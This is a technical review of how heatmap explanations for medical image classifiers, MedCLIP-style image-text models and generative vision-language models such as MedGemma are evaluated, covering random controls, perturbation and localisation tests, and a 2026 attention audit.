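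The paper suggests that the random mask may have kept some critical regions by chance, but such luck should average out over more than 1,300 scans. A more likely explanation is that random pixels scattered over a blurred scan give the network a rough view of the whole head, while a good heatmap restores only the tumour. If the network also relies on features outside the tumour, which Akter and colleagues leave open for a similar task, the rough view would help it more than the heatmap does, and the test would measure how much general context a mask restores.

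*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) describes a similar failure on a range of image classifiers. Two further metrics could not clearly separate real heatmaps from random ones, except that one of them did so for the vision transformer. Published scores therefore cannot be interpreted without a random control.

### From one architecture to another

Most of the evidence on attribution methods comes from convolutional networks, and the methods' rankings often change on transformers. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues tested 11 methods on photographs and ten collections of medical images. They averaged each method's rank over six measures, including insertion, deletion and stability. Smoothed gradients came first on a convolutional network but close to last on a vision transformer, where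 Grad-CAM came first. Occlusion came first on CLIP's image network. That network had the same design as the vision transformer, so the difference between their rankings must come from how the models were trained.

These results are only a rough guide for radiology. The study enlarged small medical images for the test, and it left out both chest X-ray collections because the models or measures behaved erratically on them. Insertion and deletion also ranked the methods differently. For the transformer on photographs, Grad-CAM had the best insertion area, 0.525, but its deletion area of 0.138 was twice that of guided integrated gradients.

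*Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (Barekatain and Glocker, 2025) compared Grad-CAM with gradient attention rollout on four transformers, using blood cell and breast ultrasound images. In the deletion test, where lower scores are better, rollout did better than Grad-CAM on two of the networks for both kinds of image, although the paper reports that Grad-CAM was consistently better. On blood cells, rollout scored 0.42 on the standard vision transformer and 0.60 on a Swin transformer, which computes attention within local windows. Grad-CAM scored 0.60 and 0.82. The paper recommends a third network, DINO, as the easiest to explain because its Grad-CAM maps had the best areas under the curve. But the area also depends on how confident a network is and how well it handles images with parts removed, so it can't be compared between networks without a random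 control for each.

Changing the images can also reverse the ranking of methods. On one set of industrial inspection images, *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) found a deletion area of 0.211 for attention rollout and 0.492 for Grad-CAM on the same transformer. On another set, RISE did better than rollout. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested 13 methods on eight networks and likewise found that rankings from convolutional networks don't reliably carry over. One of their measures, the correlation between the heat in a hidden region and the drop in the output, barely distinguished the methods.

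Two heatmap methods may differ significantly even when both are poor. In *TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025), a study of foot ulcer images, Grad-CAM located the wound better on two measures, but attention rollout had the better insertion-minus-deletion score, −0.069 against −0.116. The difference was small but statistically significant. Both scores are negative, so if the study used the same fill for both tests, both methods did worse than a random order would.

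### Evidence that can stand in for other evidence

When a heatmap method beats a well-matched random control, the regions it ranks highest affect the output more than other regions do, on average over the test images. This is stronger evidence of faithfulness than agreement with a radiologist's box. It doesn't show that those regions contain disease, that the heatmap for a particular patient is right, or that the heatmap includes everything the model uses.

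The last gap is widest when one piece of evidence can replace another. In another four-patch example, patches A and B show pneumonia in the left and right lungs. The model's confidence is 0.9 if it has either of them and 0.1 if it has neither. Occlusion hides one patch at a time, so the confidence stays at 0.9 and the map marks no patch as important. We can then compare a complete heatmap, which ranks A and B first, with a partial one that ranks A first and B last.

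By contrast, some pieces of evidence are useful only together. To judge the cardiothoracic ratio, for example, a model needs both the width of the heart and the width of the chest. Suppose the confidence is now 0.9 only if both A and B are visible.

| | Complete heatmap | Partial heatmap | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either patch is enough: deletion (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
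| Either patch is enough: insertion (higher is better) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Both patches are needed: deletion | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Both patches are needed: insertion | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

When either patch alone is enough, both the complete and the partial heatmap pass the insertion test. Deletion rates the partial heatmap worse than chance, even though the patch that heatmap ranks first is real evidence. When the model needs both patches, the results are reversed: both heatmaps pass deletion, and insertion rates the partial one worse than chance. A tester who runs only one of the tests will therefore miss one kind of incomplete heatmap.

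Hooker and colleagues recommend measuring at several levels of removal, because a sudden late drop can mean that the last of several interchangeable regions has just been removed. To identify these regions, the tester has to hide them together. Testing every pair of cells on a 16 × 16 grid would take 32,640 runs per image, so it is more practical to choose combinations based on anatomy, such as the same zone in both lungs.

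## Heatmaps for image-text matching models: the MedCLIP method and its claim to generalise

A dual-encoder model such as MedCLIP can compare an X-ray with any sentence the user types, so one X-ray can have a different heatmap for each sentence. In *Envisioning MedCLIP*, Hashmi, Mahapatra and Yaqub (2024) applied four standard attribution methods to this model, concluded that all four failed, and proposed their own method. They also claimed that their way of assessing explanations would carry over to other vision-language models, including future ones.

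### How MedCLIP scores an X-ray against a sentence

Earlier medical models of this type learned from X-rays paired with their own reports. They treated every other patient's report as a mismatch, even if it described the same disease. In *MedCLIP*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) separated the images from their reports. They extracted the findings from each image's labels and each report sentence, and trained the model to give an image and a sentence a high similarity when their findings agree.

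MedCLIP's image vector $u(x)$ and text vector $v(t)$ have 512 numbers each. The score is their cosine similarity times a learned scale $\gamma$:

$$L(x,t) = \gamma\, \frac{u(x)\cdot v(t)}{\lVert u(x)\rVert\,\lVert v(t)\rVert}$$

The scale is the same for every image and sentence, so it doesn't affect which sentence wins.

The transformer version of MedCLIP correctly classified 59% of X-rays from CheXpert and 50% from MIMIC-CXR on test sets with five findings, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. Hashmi and colleagues generated explanations for this version using images from MIMIC-CXR.

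### The same heatmap for every disease

The four methods were gradients, occlusion, integrated gradients and Grad-Shapley, which averages gradients over randomly drawn baselines. Hashmi and colleagues computed a heatmap for each class, and the maps looked much the same. They marked large parts of the image as important, often including pixels outside the patient's body. The researchers considered this a failure of the methods because radiologists look in different places for different diseases.

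But the model could also be at fault. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which MedCLIP's predicted probabilities clustered around 0.5 when it classified X-rays by comparing them with sentences. If the scores for two sentences rise and fall together, faithful heatmaps for those sentences should look alike.

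The earlier work also found that MedCLIP did better on X-rays with chest drains than on those without. To look for such shortcuts, Pedersen and colleagues attached 17 small classifiers to successive stages of MedCLIP's convolutional version. For pneumothorax, the classifiers' confidence differed little between patients with and without the disease until the 13th of 16 blocks. Then confidence rose for patients with pneumothorax, and among patients without it, confidence stayed higher for those who had a drain. This fits a shortcut based on a local object, though the evidence is fairly weak. The final classifier did only slightly better on X-rays with drains (an area under the ROC curve of 0.840, against 0.812 without), and three of the five "no drain" images the researchers inspected did contain a drain.

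### A heatmap for each of the 512 numbers

The method of Hashmi and colleagues starts from the image vector instead of the final score. It has three steps:

1. Apply an attribution method $M$ to the image network once for each number in the image vector. This gives 512 heatmaps, $F_i = M(u_i, x)$, each showing which pixels influence one number.
2. Turn the prompt (the sentence or class name) into its vector $v(t)$ and multiply it by the learned scale.
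3. Add up the 512 heatmaps, each weighted by the matching number in the text vector:

$$H(x,t) = \sum_{i=1}^{512} v_i(t)\, F_i(x)$$

Take an image of 2 × 2 pixels, all with a brightness of 1, and an image vector of two numbers. The first number is three times the top-left pixel plus the bottom-right pixel. The second is twice the top-right pixel plus the bottom-right pixel. The image vector is then $u = (4, 3)$. Covering each pixel in turn with black gives the two occlusion heatmaps:

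$$F_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad F_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose prompt A has the text vector (0.6, 0.8) and prompt B has (−0.6, 0.8). The weighted sums are

$$H_A = 0.6F_1 + 0.8F_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1.8 & 1.6\\ 0 & 1.4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad H_B = -0.6F_1 + 0.8F_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -1.8 & 1.6\\ 0 & 0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

The top-left pixel is the strongest evidence for A and counts equally strongly against B.

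The 512 heatmaps depend only on the image, so a new prompt needs only a new text vector and a new sum. Hashmi and colleagues therefore call the method very efficient, but this is doubtful for gradients. The 512 heatmaps take 512 backward passes through the network, while an ordinary gradient heatmap of the score takes one per prompt. The researchers wrote ten prompts for each of the 14 classes in MIMIC-CXR, which makes at most 154 prompts with the class names added. Computing a separate heatmap for each prompt would have taken fewer backward passes. The method does save computation with occlusion, because a single run on a covered image yields all 512 numbers, and the tester can store them and compare them with any sentence later.

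### What the weighted sum amounts to

Many attribution methods are linear in the target score. If the target is a weighted sum of several quantities, its heatmap is the same weighted sum of their heatmaps. Plain gradients have this property because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. Integrated gradients inherit it as long as the baseline stays fixed, and occlusion has it because it only subtracts one output from another. For any such method,

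$$\sum_i v_i\, M(u_i, x) = M\Big(\sum_i v_i u_i,\; x\Big) = M(u\cdot v,\; x)$$

The left side is the three-step heatmap. The right side is the heatmap that the standard method gives when the target is the unnormalised score $u \cdot v$, without computing 512 separate maps. In the example, the unnormalised score for A is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8. Covering the top-left pixel changes the image vector to (1, 3) and lowers the score to 3.0. This drop of 1.8 equals the pixel's value in $H_A$.

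Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) had already used this identity in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, for networks that output vectors without labels. They weighted the heatmap for each number in the vector by that number, and pointed out that a single heatmap of the combined score gives the same result with much less computation.

The two sides may not match for two of the four methods. Grad-Shapley uses random samples, so the two sides match exactly only if every heatmap uses the same ones. Hashmi and colleagues describe their gradient method as plain gradients but cite the paper that introduced guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals and so is not linear.

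The method of Hashmi and colleagues is therefore not a new kind of attribution. If the attribution method is linear, their heatmap can differ from the standard one only if some other step differs. The table shows what four such steps do to the example, with the pixels in the order top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right.

| Step | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, unchanged | 1.8, 1.6, 0, 1.4 | −1.8, 1.6, 0, 0.2 |
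| Normalising the image vector | 0.01, 0.18, 0, 0.02 | −0.57, 0.39, 0, 0.06 |
| Taking absolute values of the result | 1.8, 1.6, 0, 1.4 | 1.8, 1.6, 0, 0.2 |
| Rescaling each $F_i$ to a maximum of 1 before summing | 0.6, 0.8, 0, 0.6 | −0.6, 0.8, 0, 0.2 |
| Averaging the two prompts into one class | 0, 1.6, 0, 0.8 | 0, 1.6, 0, 0.8 |

**Normalising.** MedCLIP divides by the length of the image vector, so its output depends only on the vector's direction. Covering the top-left pixel swings the vector from one side of prompt A to the other and leaves the angle nearly the same. The pixel therefore has almost no effect on MedCLIP's score for A, although the weighted sum ranks it first. For gradients, the correction is simple. With $s$ for the cosine similarity and hats for vectors scaled to length 1,

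$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x} = \frac{1}{\lVert u\rVert}\sum_i \big(\hat v_i - s\,\hat u_i\big)\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x}$$

Changing the weights from $\hat v_i$ to $\hat v_i - s\,\hat u_i$ gives the correct result from the same 512 heatmaps. For occlusion, the tester can instead normalise the stored vector of each covered image. Integrated gradients must be recalculated, because the vector's length changes along the path from the baseline.

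Taking absolute values can make heatmaps for different prompts look alike. The two heatmaps in the example have a correlation of −0.12 with their signs and 0.77 without them. Taking absolute values before summing can also make the result wrong, because a pixel that raises one number and lowers another by the same amount may have no effect on the score, yet its two contributions would add up instead of cancelling.

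**Rescaling** every $F_i$ to the same maximum lets a number that barely responds to the image affect the heatmap as much as one that responds strongly. In the example, this moves prompt A's hottest pixel from the top left to the top right.

**Combining prompts.** An average of several prompts' scores is still linear, so its heatmap is the average of the prompts' heatmaps. That average can differ from each of them. For example, the top-left pixel is decisive for both prompts but disappears from the averaged heatmap, because its positive contribution to one score cancels its negative contribution to the other.

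### Why the two sets of heatmaps might differ

Hashmi and colleagues' method produced focused heatmaps that moved when the prompt changed, unlike those from the standard methods. The weighted sum alone can't explain this difference, so one of the other steps is probably responsible.

Normalisation is an unlikely cause. Without it, the heatmap also credits pixels that only lengthen the image vector, and this extra credit has the same spatial pattern for every prompt. Leaving out normalisation should therefore tend to make the heatmaps for different prompts more alike.

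The choice of prompts is a better candidate. The standard heatmaps explained MedCLIP's "prompt-classifier", which scores a class from a set of sentences. The example code on the model's PyPI download page generates ten prompts per class and turns on the option to combine them. Each new heatmap explained a single sentence or class name. One of the sentences was "mild linear atelectasis at the mid lung zone". If the others in its set named other zones, a heatmap for the whole set would probably spread over all the named zones.

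The handling of signs may also explain the difference. The researchers used Captum, a software library of attribution methods, whose plain-gradient function returns absolute values by default. Its standard display function also shows absolute values and rescales every heatmap, according to Captum's *Utilities* documentation. The paper doesn't give the settings, but if the researchers kept these defaults for the standard methods and drew their own heatmaps differently, the display alone could have made the standard methods' heatmaps look uniform.

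One could test this by running a standard method on $u \cdot v$ for the same X-ray and sentence and displaying the result in the same way as the three-step heatmap. For a linear method, the two heatmaps should be identical. If they aren't, adding normalisation, absolute values, rescaling and combined prompts one at a time would show what causes the difference.

### What the evidence was and what could generalise

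Hashmi and colleagues used 2,000 randomly chosen X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and judged the heatmaps by eye. They report that the highlighted areas closely match clinical practice, which is a claim about plausibility. They ran no localisation, randomisation or perturbation test. MedCLIP's training data included most of MIMIC-CXR, so most of the sample probably came from that training data unless the researchers excluded those images.

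The heatmap method generalises to any model that ends in a dot product between an image vector and a text vector, which includes CLIP and most of its medical descendants. It doesn't work directly for models that mix image and text tokens inside the network, because they have no image vector that is independent of the text. Hashmi and colleagues suggest following whatever fusion a model uses, but for these models that amounts to choosing a target score and computing an ordinary heatmap.

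The MedCLIP paper tested its heatmaps by keeping the image fixed, changing the text, and checking whether the heatmap changed. This prompt-swap check could apply more widely, since it requires no dot product. It is the text-side counterpart of the randomisation test, and it is quick and needs no boxes drawn by radiologists.

### Making the prompt-swap check stricter

By eye, any visible change counts as success. A stricter version needs some prompts that should change the heatmap and some that shouldn't.

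| Change to the prompt | What a sound heatmap should do |
|---|---|
| Same meaning in other words ("the heart is enlarged", "cardiomegaly") | Stay nearly the same, if the score does |
| Another finding that is also present, in a different place | Move |
| The wrong side ("fluid on the right" when it is on the left) | Not simply jump to the healthy side |
| A finding that is absent | Show little positive evidence before rescaling |

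With $\operatorname{sim}$ for a similarity measure such as rank correlation, $t'$ for a paraphrase of prompt $t$ and $t''$ for a different finding, the result for one image is

$$D = \operatorname{sim}\big(H(x,t), H(x,t')\big) - \operatorname{sim}\big(H(x,t), H(x,t'')\big)$$

A clearly positive $D$ means that the heatmap changes more when the meaning changes than when only the wording does. A value near zero can mean that the heatmap does not change with the text or that it changes with every rewording, so the two similarities should also be reported separately.

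A near-zero result is evidence against the attribution method only if the model distinguishes the prompts. If its scores for pneumonia and pneumothorax hardly differ from one patient to the next, similar heatmaps may be correct. For linear methods, subtracting one heatmap from the other helps, because the difference is the heatmap of the difference between the two unnormalised scores. In the example, $H_A - H_B$ is 3.6 at the top left, 1.2 at the bottom right and zero elsewhere. It shows what favours A over B and leaves out the top-right pixel, which supports both equally.

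Passing the check is even weaker evidence. The weighted sum uses the text vector as its weights, so its heatmap will change with the prompt even if the image network's parameters are random. Running the check on a randomised model as well would show how much change to expect from the formula alone.

Some newer methods also put the text into the heatmap in another way. *MATEX* (2026), a method for medical image-text models, combines gradients of the similarity score and attention rollout with smooth regional maps derived from the text, which serve as a prior. If such a map highlights the left lower lung because the prompt mentions it, the heatmap will shift correctly from prompt to prompt and match many of the boxes radiologists drew, regardless of what evidence the model used.

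The prompt should appear next to the heatmap. *Expandable Modality Experts for Medical Vision-Language Learning* (2026) does this for five medical models of this type. It also states that each heatmap explains one sentence about the true diagnosis, even when the model chose another diagnosis or averaged several prompts to reach its answer. A heatmap made this way can look convincing on an X-ray the model misdiagnosed.

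### Similarity heatmaps

Many researchers skip attribution and compare the text with each patch directly. If $p_j$ is the vector that the image network's last layer produces for patch $j$, the heat of the patch is its cosine similarity to the text:

$$S_j = \frac{p_j \cdot v(t)}{\lVert p_j\rVert\,\lVert v(t)\rVert}$$

This similarity heatmap needs only one run of the model and no gradients. It is closely related to the weighted sum. If a model averages its $n$ patch vectors to get the image vector, then $u\cdot v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j p_j \cdot v$, so the patches' dot products, each divided by $n$, add up exactly to the unnormalised score. But as with raw attention, the layers have mixed information between tokens, so a patch in the corner can score highly because of something in the lung.

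On everyday photographs, *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2023) found that CLIP's similarity heatmaps tend to highlight the background more than the object the text names, with scattered hot spots in irrelevant places. *Exploring Visual Interpretability for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2022) traced the emphasis on the background to CLIP's pooling step, which combines the image patches into one vector.

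Heatmaps can also highlight blank areas. ColPali, a model that finds document pages matching a query, produces a similarity heatmap for each word of the query. *ColPali* (2024) shows heatmaps in which a few empty white patches score highly, and suggests that the network reuses such patches to store information about the whole page. Models like MedCLIP may reuse the black margins of a chest X-ray in the same way, which could explain some of the high scores outside the body in their heatmaps.

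Zimmermann and Boussard (2025), in *Needle in a Patched Haystack*, tested similarity heatmaps on images where the right answer was known. They divided each image into a grid that matched the model's patches and made one patch special. In the easiest set, the special patch was black and the others were white. In the harder sets, it contained a word, and the others were blank or contained a different word or filler text. They moved the special patch through every position and recorded whether it was the hottest patch in the heatmap. They tested ColPali, a similar model called ColQwen, and Gemma 3, a general vision-language model, and compared the results with guessing.

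On the black-and-white images, ColPali's hottest patch was never the special one, although the special patch usually ranked near the top. The errors depended on position. ColPali did poorly along the borders and in an O-shaped region near the bottom left, while ColQwen's results varied along a gradient from the bottom left. All three models improved as the images became more like real documents.

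Zimmermann and Boussard argue that similarity has no direct link to the model's decision. This is slightly overstated for ColPali, which scores a page by finding the best-matching patch for each word of the query and adding up those similarities, so the hottest patch for a word determines part of the score. Their stronger objection is that the patch's vector may describe other parts of the page. Their images also can't fully distinguish a bad heatmap from a bad model, because a model trained to match text with documents may not represent a lone black square well.

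The design would still be useful for X-rays. A tester could put the same small marker at each position on the grid, with a prompt that describes it, and record where the heatmap highlights it. A method that always fails near the edge of the image is a poor choice for findings there, and an average hit rate would hide this. Other weaknesses would need separate tests. For example, imperceptible changes to the input can move CLIP's heatmaps without changing its predictions.

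### Seven models on chest X-rays

*XBENCH* (Luo, Shu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest localisation test of such models. It compared seven CLIP-style models, not including MedCLIP, on seven collections of chest X-rays, with 36 findings and 12,601 cases. CLIP learned from everyday images and BiomedCLIP from figures in scientific articles, while the other five learned from chest X-rays. The heatmaps came from patch similarity or from cross-attention, in which the text draws on image patches through attention weights. The table gives hit rates in per cent, averaged over findings where there are several.

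| Model | Pneumonia | Pneumothorax | ChestX-ray14 (8 findings) | VinDr-CXR (21 findings) | CheXlocalize (13 findings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 7.4 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| BiomedCLIP | 12.6 | 1.0 | 9.1 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| MAVL | 29.3 | 2.8 | 31.3 | 15.9 | 17.5 |
| MedKLIP | 42.8 | 1.6 | 40.1 | 23.7 | 18.1 |
| KAD | 70.1 | 2.5 | 43.6 | 18.4 | 24.2 |
| DeViDe | 70.8 | 3.4 | 49.2 | 21.5 | 27.0 |
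| CARZero | 83.7 | 5.6 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 33.4 |

CARZero did best on every collection, but its scores varied greatly between findings. On ChestX-ray14 it hit 99.3% of enlarged hearts and 24.1% of nodules. On VinDr-CXR it hit only 2.1% of interstitial lung disease (scarring or inflammation of the lung tissue), compared with 40.6% for MedKLIP.

XBench has no random control, but its results are enough to estimate one roughly. On pneumonia, CLIP and BiomedCLIP have exactly the same IoU at their best threshold, 11.97%. The most likely reason is that no threshold did better than marking the whole image, which would make the IoU equal to the share of the image that the boxes fill. If so, a random point would hit pneumonia about 12% of the time, so BiomedCLIP's hit rate of 12.6% is no better than chance and CLIP's 7.4% is worse. A heatmap that favours the background would be expected to score below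 chance.

The same reasoning gives a chance level of about 1.6% for pneumothorax, so CARZero's hit rate of 5.6% is more than three times chance, though still very low. Its hit rate for pneumothorax was 42.9% on ChestX-ray14, which uses boxes instead of thin outlines. For enlarged hearts, even a hit rate of 99.3% is no better than that of Qiu's fixed control box.

Some of the averages depend on very few cases. CARZero scored 100% on collarbone fractures in VinDr-CXR while the other six models scored zero, which suggests that the scores come from only one or two X-rays. Yet that one score adds nearly five points to CARZero's average of 39.1%.

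Luo and colleagues also report that, across seven models, those that classify better locate disease better, with an $R^2$ of 0.92 between the area under the ROC curve and the hit rate. The large gap between the two general models and the five trained on chest X-rays probably accounts for much of this correlation. CLIP and BiomedCLIP compare final image and text vectors and have no cross-attention between text and image, so their heatmaps were presumably based on similarity. Some of their poorer localisation could therefore come from the type of heatmap rather than the model. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the relation is also weak within a single model. Models classified small findings such as calcifications and nodules well but often failed to locate them.

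Using each model's best threshold instead of the standard 0.5 raised the Dice score, a measure of overlap similar to IoU, by 11.8 points for DeViDe, 5.9 for CARZero and only 0.4 for BiomedCLIP. Luo and colleagues regard a small gain as an advantage because the model needs little tuning, but BiomedCLIP's may be small because no threshold helps.

XBench measures only localisation. A few perturbation tests of such models exist, on everyday photographs. Agarwal (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Visual-Language Model Explanations*, found better deletion scores when CLIP classified images by comparing them with sentences than when it had an extra classification layer trained for the task. Scores improved by 18.5% on cars and 5.4% on occupations. But the study did not test deletion in a random order, so a difference in the two versions' initial confidence could explain the improvement.

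*Grad-ECLIP* (2025) uses a better outcome. It hides image regions in the order the heatmap ranks them and measures whether CLIP can still match the picture with its caption among many others. This depends on how the right caption compares with the others, so an equal drop in all similarities doesn't affect it. The test also works in the other direction, deleting the caption's words one at a time in the order a text heatmap ranks them. The paper warns that localisation scores do not measure faithfulness. *MedGrad E-CLIP* (2025) adapted the method to skin lesions and used example pictures to argue that its heatmaps were better than those of Grad-ECLIP and Grad-CAM.

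## Auditing the heatmaps of models that write answers

A generative VLM such as MedGemma mixes image and question tokens through dozens of layers, whereas MedCLIP ends with a single comparison of two vectors. Heatmaps for generative VLMs usually show attention, but whoever makes one must choose among a great many attention maps.

### Which layer, which head, which word?

MedGemma-4B has 34 layers. If each had eight heads, every token would have 272 attention maps over the image, and a six-token answer would have 1,632. Choosing one of these maps after seeing the radiologist's box can make any model look good. Suppose a lesion fills 7% of the image and each of a token's 272 maps has an independent 7% chance of peaking inside it. At least one map will almost certainly peak inside the lesion, even if none of them is related to it.

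Averaging the maps removes that temptation, but the many uninformative heads may obscure the few informative ones. In *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead ranked the heads by how well their attention matched boxes around objects in everyday photographs, then used the best 20 on medical images. The boxes on the medical images therefore couldn't influence which heads were chosen. In a separate layer-by-layer analysis, they also corrected for regions that receive high attention whatever the question, using the attention map for a generic request to describe the image.

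Choosing which word's heatmap to show is easiest for a yes/no question, where the natural choice is the attention of the token just before the answer. A sentence such as "There is a small effusion on the left" has separate maps for "effusion" and "left", and it isn't obvious which explains the diagnosis. Some image content also reaches the answer indirectly. If the image comes before the question, the word "effusion" in the question can attend to the base of the lung in an early layer, and the last token can then attend to that word. The last token's attention weights on the image don't include this route.

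Generative VLMs also have strong biases learned from text. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan) replaced X-rays with plain grey images. MedGemma-4B still gave the same yes/no answer as with the real X-ray 66.4% of the time, and the larger MedGemma-27B did so 85.0% of the time. The 66.4% is less alarming than it sounds, because a model that answers "yes" for half of the real X-rays would match any fixed answer to the grey image half the time.

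The wording of the question can also change the answer. In layer 17 of MedGemma-4B, the two researchers found an internal feature that responds to formal questions ("Is there radiographic evidence of cardiomegaly?") and hardly at all to casual ones ("Big heart?"). When the feature is active, the model leans towards "no". In 158 pairs of questions where rewording had reversed the answer, cancelling the change in this feature restored 45% of the yes/no margin on average. No region of the X-ray can account for that part of the margin, so a heatmap can't show it. Text can also sway written explanations. In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, which covers six VLMs, cues planted in the text shifted the explanations more than visual cues did.

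### The audit of July 2026

The most thorough test of these heatmaps so far is an audit Sadanandan and Behzadan published in July 2026. They mainly tested the original MedGemma-4B and two versions they had fine-tuned with LoRA, a technique that trains small additional weight matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The "targeted" version applies LoRA to layers 15 to 19, and the "full" version applies it to all 34. This kind of fine-tuning makes the model's answers more consistent when a question is reworded.

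The researchers added three other VLMs: LLaVA-RAD, the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B, and CheXagent-2-3b, a chest X-ray specialist. They also included two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers, a DenseNet-121 and a ResNet-50, with Grad-CAM heatmaps. (The audit lists Gemma 2 as the model underlying MedGemma. According to Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), it is Gemma 3, but the slip doesn't affect the measurements.)

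To count as faithful in the audit, a heatmap must overlap the radiologists' markings more than control regions do, and its hot patches must be the ones that change the answer when hidden.

### Boxes and outlines

The box test used 637 PadChest questions about findings that radiologists had boxed. Sadanandan and Behzadan took MedGemma's attention, averaged over all heads and over layers 10 to 20, kept the hottest tenth of the patches, and measured their coverage of the true box and of three control boxes. These are the results for the original model:

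| Box | Coverage |
|---|---|
| True box | 0.037 |
| Shifted box | 0.042 |
| Box of random size | 0.048 |
| Random box far from the finding | 0.052 |

The true box ranked last, but its 95% confidence interval (0.031 to 0.044) includes the value for the shifted box. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the attention doesn't favour the lesion than that it avoids it. The two fine-tuned versions followed the same pattern, as did nine different groups of layers. LLaVA-RAD's coverage of the true box was only 0.012. Control boxes may have had an advantage if some fell outside the chest, since transformers can put a lot of attention on empty patches.

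The outline test compared raw attention, attention rollout, gradient-weighted attention and Winsor-CAM (a relative of Grad-CAM) on 643 CheXlocalize cases with ten kinds of finding. No VLM heatmap had more than 22% of its heat inside the outline. The hit rate, the share of cases in which the heatmap's hottest point fell on the finding, varied widely. It was 0.3% for rollout and zero for raw attention on Qwen3-VL. For raw attention on MedGemma, it rose from 7.2% with the original model to 42.9% with the fully fine-tuned one. Gradient-weighted attention reached 44% to 51%.

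The 22% limit is meaningful only when compared with a control. The highest share, 0.214, came from raw attention on a fine-tuned MedGemma, and the largest lead of any VLM heatmap over a shuffled control was 0.066. If both figures belong to the same heatmaps, as they appear to, the control scored 0.148, so about 70% of the heat inside the outline is not specific to the patient. The lead is still positive, so MedGemma's attention beat its control on CheXlocalize, though not on PadChest. The audit's summary that overlap with the true region never beats the controls therefore applies only to the boxes.

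### Hiding one patch at a time

The third test uses occlusion maps of PadChest images. Sadanandan and Behzadan covered each of the 256 patches with grey in turn and recorded $\delta$, the fall in the margin of the model's answer. They then measured the rank correlation (Spearman's $\rho$) between this occlusion map and the attention map. With $d$ for the difference between a patch's two ranks and $n$ patches,

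$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A value of 1 means that both maps rank the patches in the same order, and −1 means that one order is the reverse of the other. Take an image with four patches:

| Patch | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Fall in the margin, $\delta$ | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.2 |

Covering patch C made the model more confident. If we rank the patches by $\delta$ with its sign, C comes last and $\rho$ is 0. If we rank them by the size of the change, C comes second and $\rho$ is −0.2. The audit reports both. Comparing by size is arguably fairer, because attention has no sign.

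The next table gives the signed version, along with the share of each map's mass that lies in the radiologist's box.

| Model | $\rho$ | Occlusion map in box | Attention in box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, original | −0.098 | 0.148 | 0.087 |
| MedGemma-4B, targeted fine-tuning | −0.050 | 0.147 | 0.085 |
| MedGemma-4B, full fine-tuning | −0.168 | 0.180 | 0.091 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | 0.031 | 0.198 |
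| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 0.005 | 0.066 |

All the confidence intervals for $\rho$ exclude zero. Fine-tuning MedGemma on 12,000 examples instead of 500 also left the correlation negative, at −0.115 for the targeted version and −0.145 for the full one. With the comparison by size, raw attention (−0.20 to −0.26) and integrated gradients (−0.21 to −0.28) did worse. Rollout and gradient-weighted attention were similarly negative. Winsor-CAM was close to zero, and RISE was about +0.01.

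These correlations are small, but even a heatmap that finds every important patch might not score much higher. If only a fraction $p$ of the patches matter, and a heatmap ranks all of them above the rest but orders the patches randomly within each group, the expected correlation is about $3p(1-p)$, or 0.14 for 13 important patches out of 256.

The negative values are harder to explain by random error, which pulls a correlation towards zero and not below it. By the same formula, though, only about 25 very hot patches whose removal changes nothing would be enough to produce −0.26. Some transformers seem to reuse empty patches for storage, and those patches would fit that description. MedGemma's attention map is probably mostly unrelated to what matters, with some hot spots in useless places, rather than the reverse of what matters.

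Results on 300 questions from another dataset, VinDr-CXR, support this milder reading. The correlations for the three MedGemma versions were slightly positive, at 0.053 to 0.061. Attention was no better at locating the disease on this dataset. It put more mass in the true box than the shuffled control did in only 27% to 33% of cases, compared with about half expected from an uninformative map. The negative correlations emphasized in the audit's abstract come from PadChest. Across both datasets, the evidence shows no dependable relation between MedGemma's attention and the patches that affect its answer.

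### A positive correlation that means little, and a model without a heatmap

LLaVA-RAD is the only VLM with a positive correlation on PadChest, but it is also the model that almost always gives the same answer without the image. *PSF-Med* leaves out LLaVA-RAD's PadChest results because the model showed a degenerate bias towards "yes" there. A rank correlation ignores the size of the 256 changes in the margin, so the +0.137 reflects small fluctuations around an answer that was going to be "yes" anyway.

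Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout report a result compatible with this in *Do Clinical VLMs Need Dense Visual Tokens?* They built their own version of the model and averaged all 1,369 image tokens into one, which destroys nearly all information about where things are. The model's reports were as good as before. A heatmap can show little about a model that needs so little spatial detail. However, their task was writing reports, and the average still describes the image as a whole, so their result doesn't mean that the model ignores the image.

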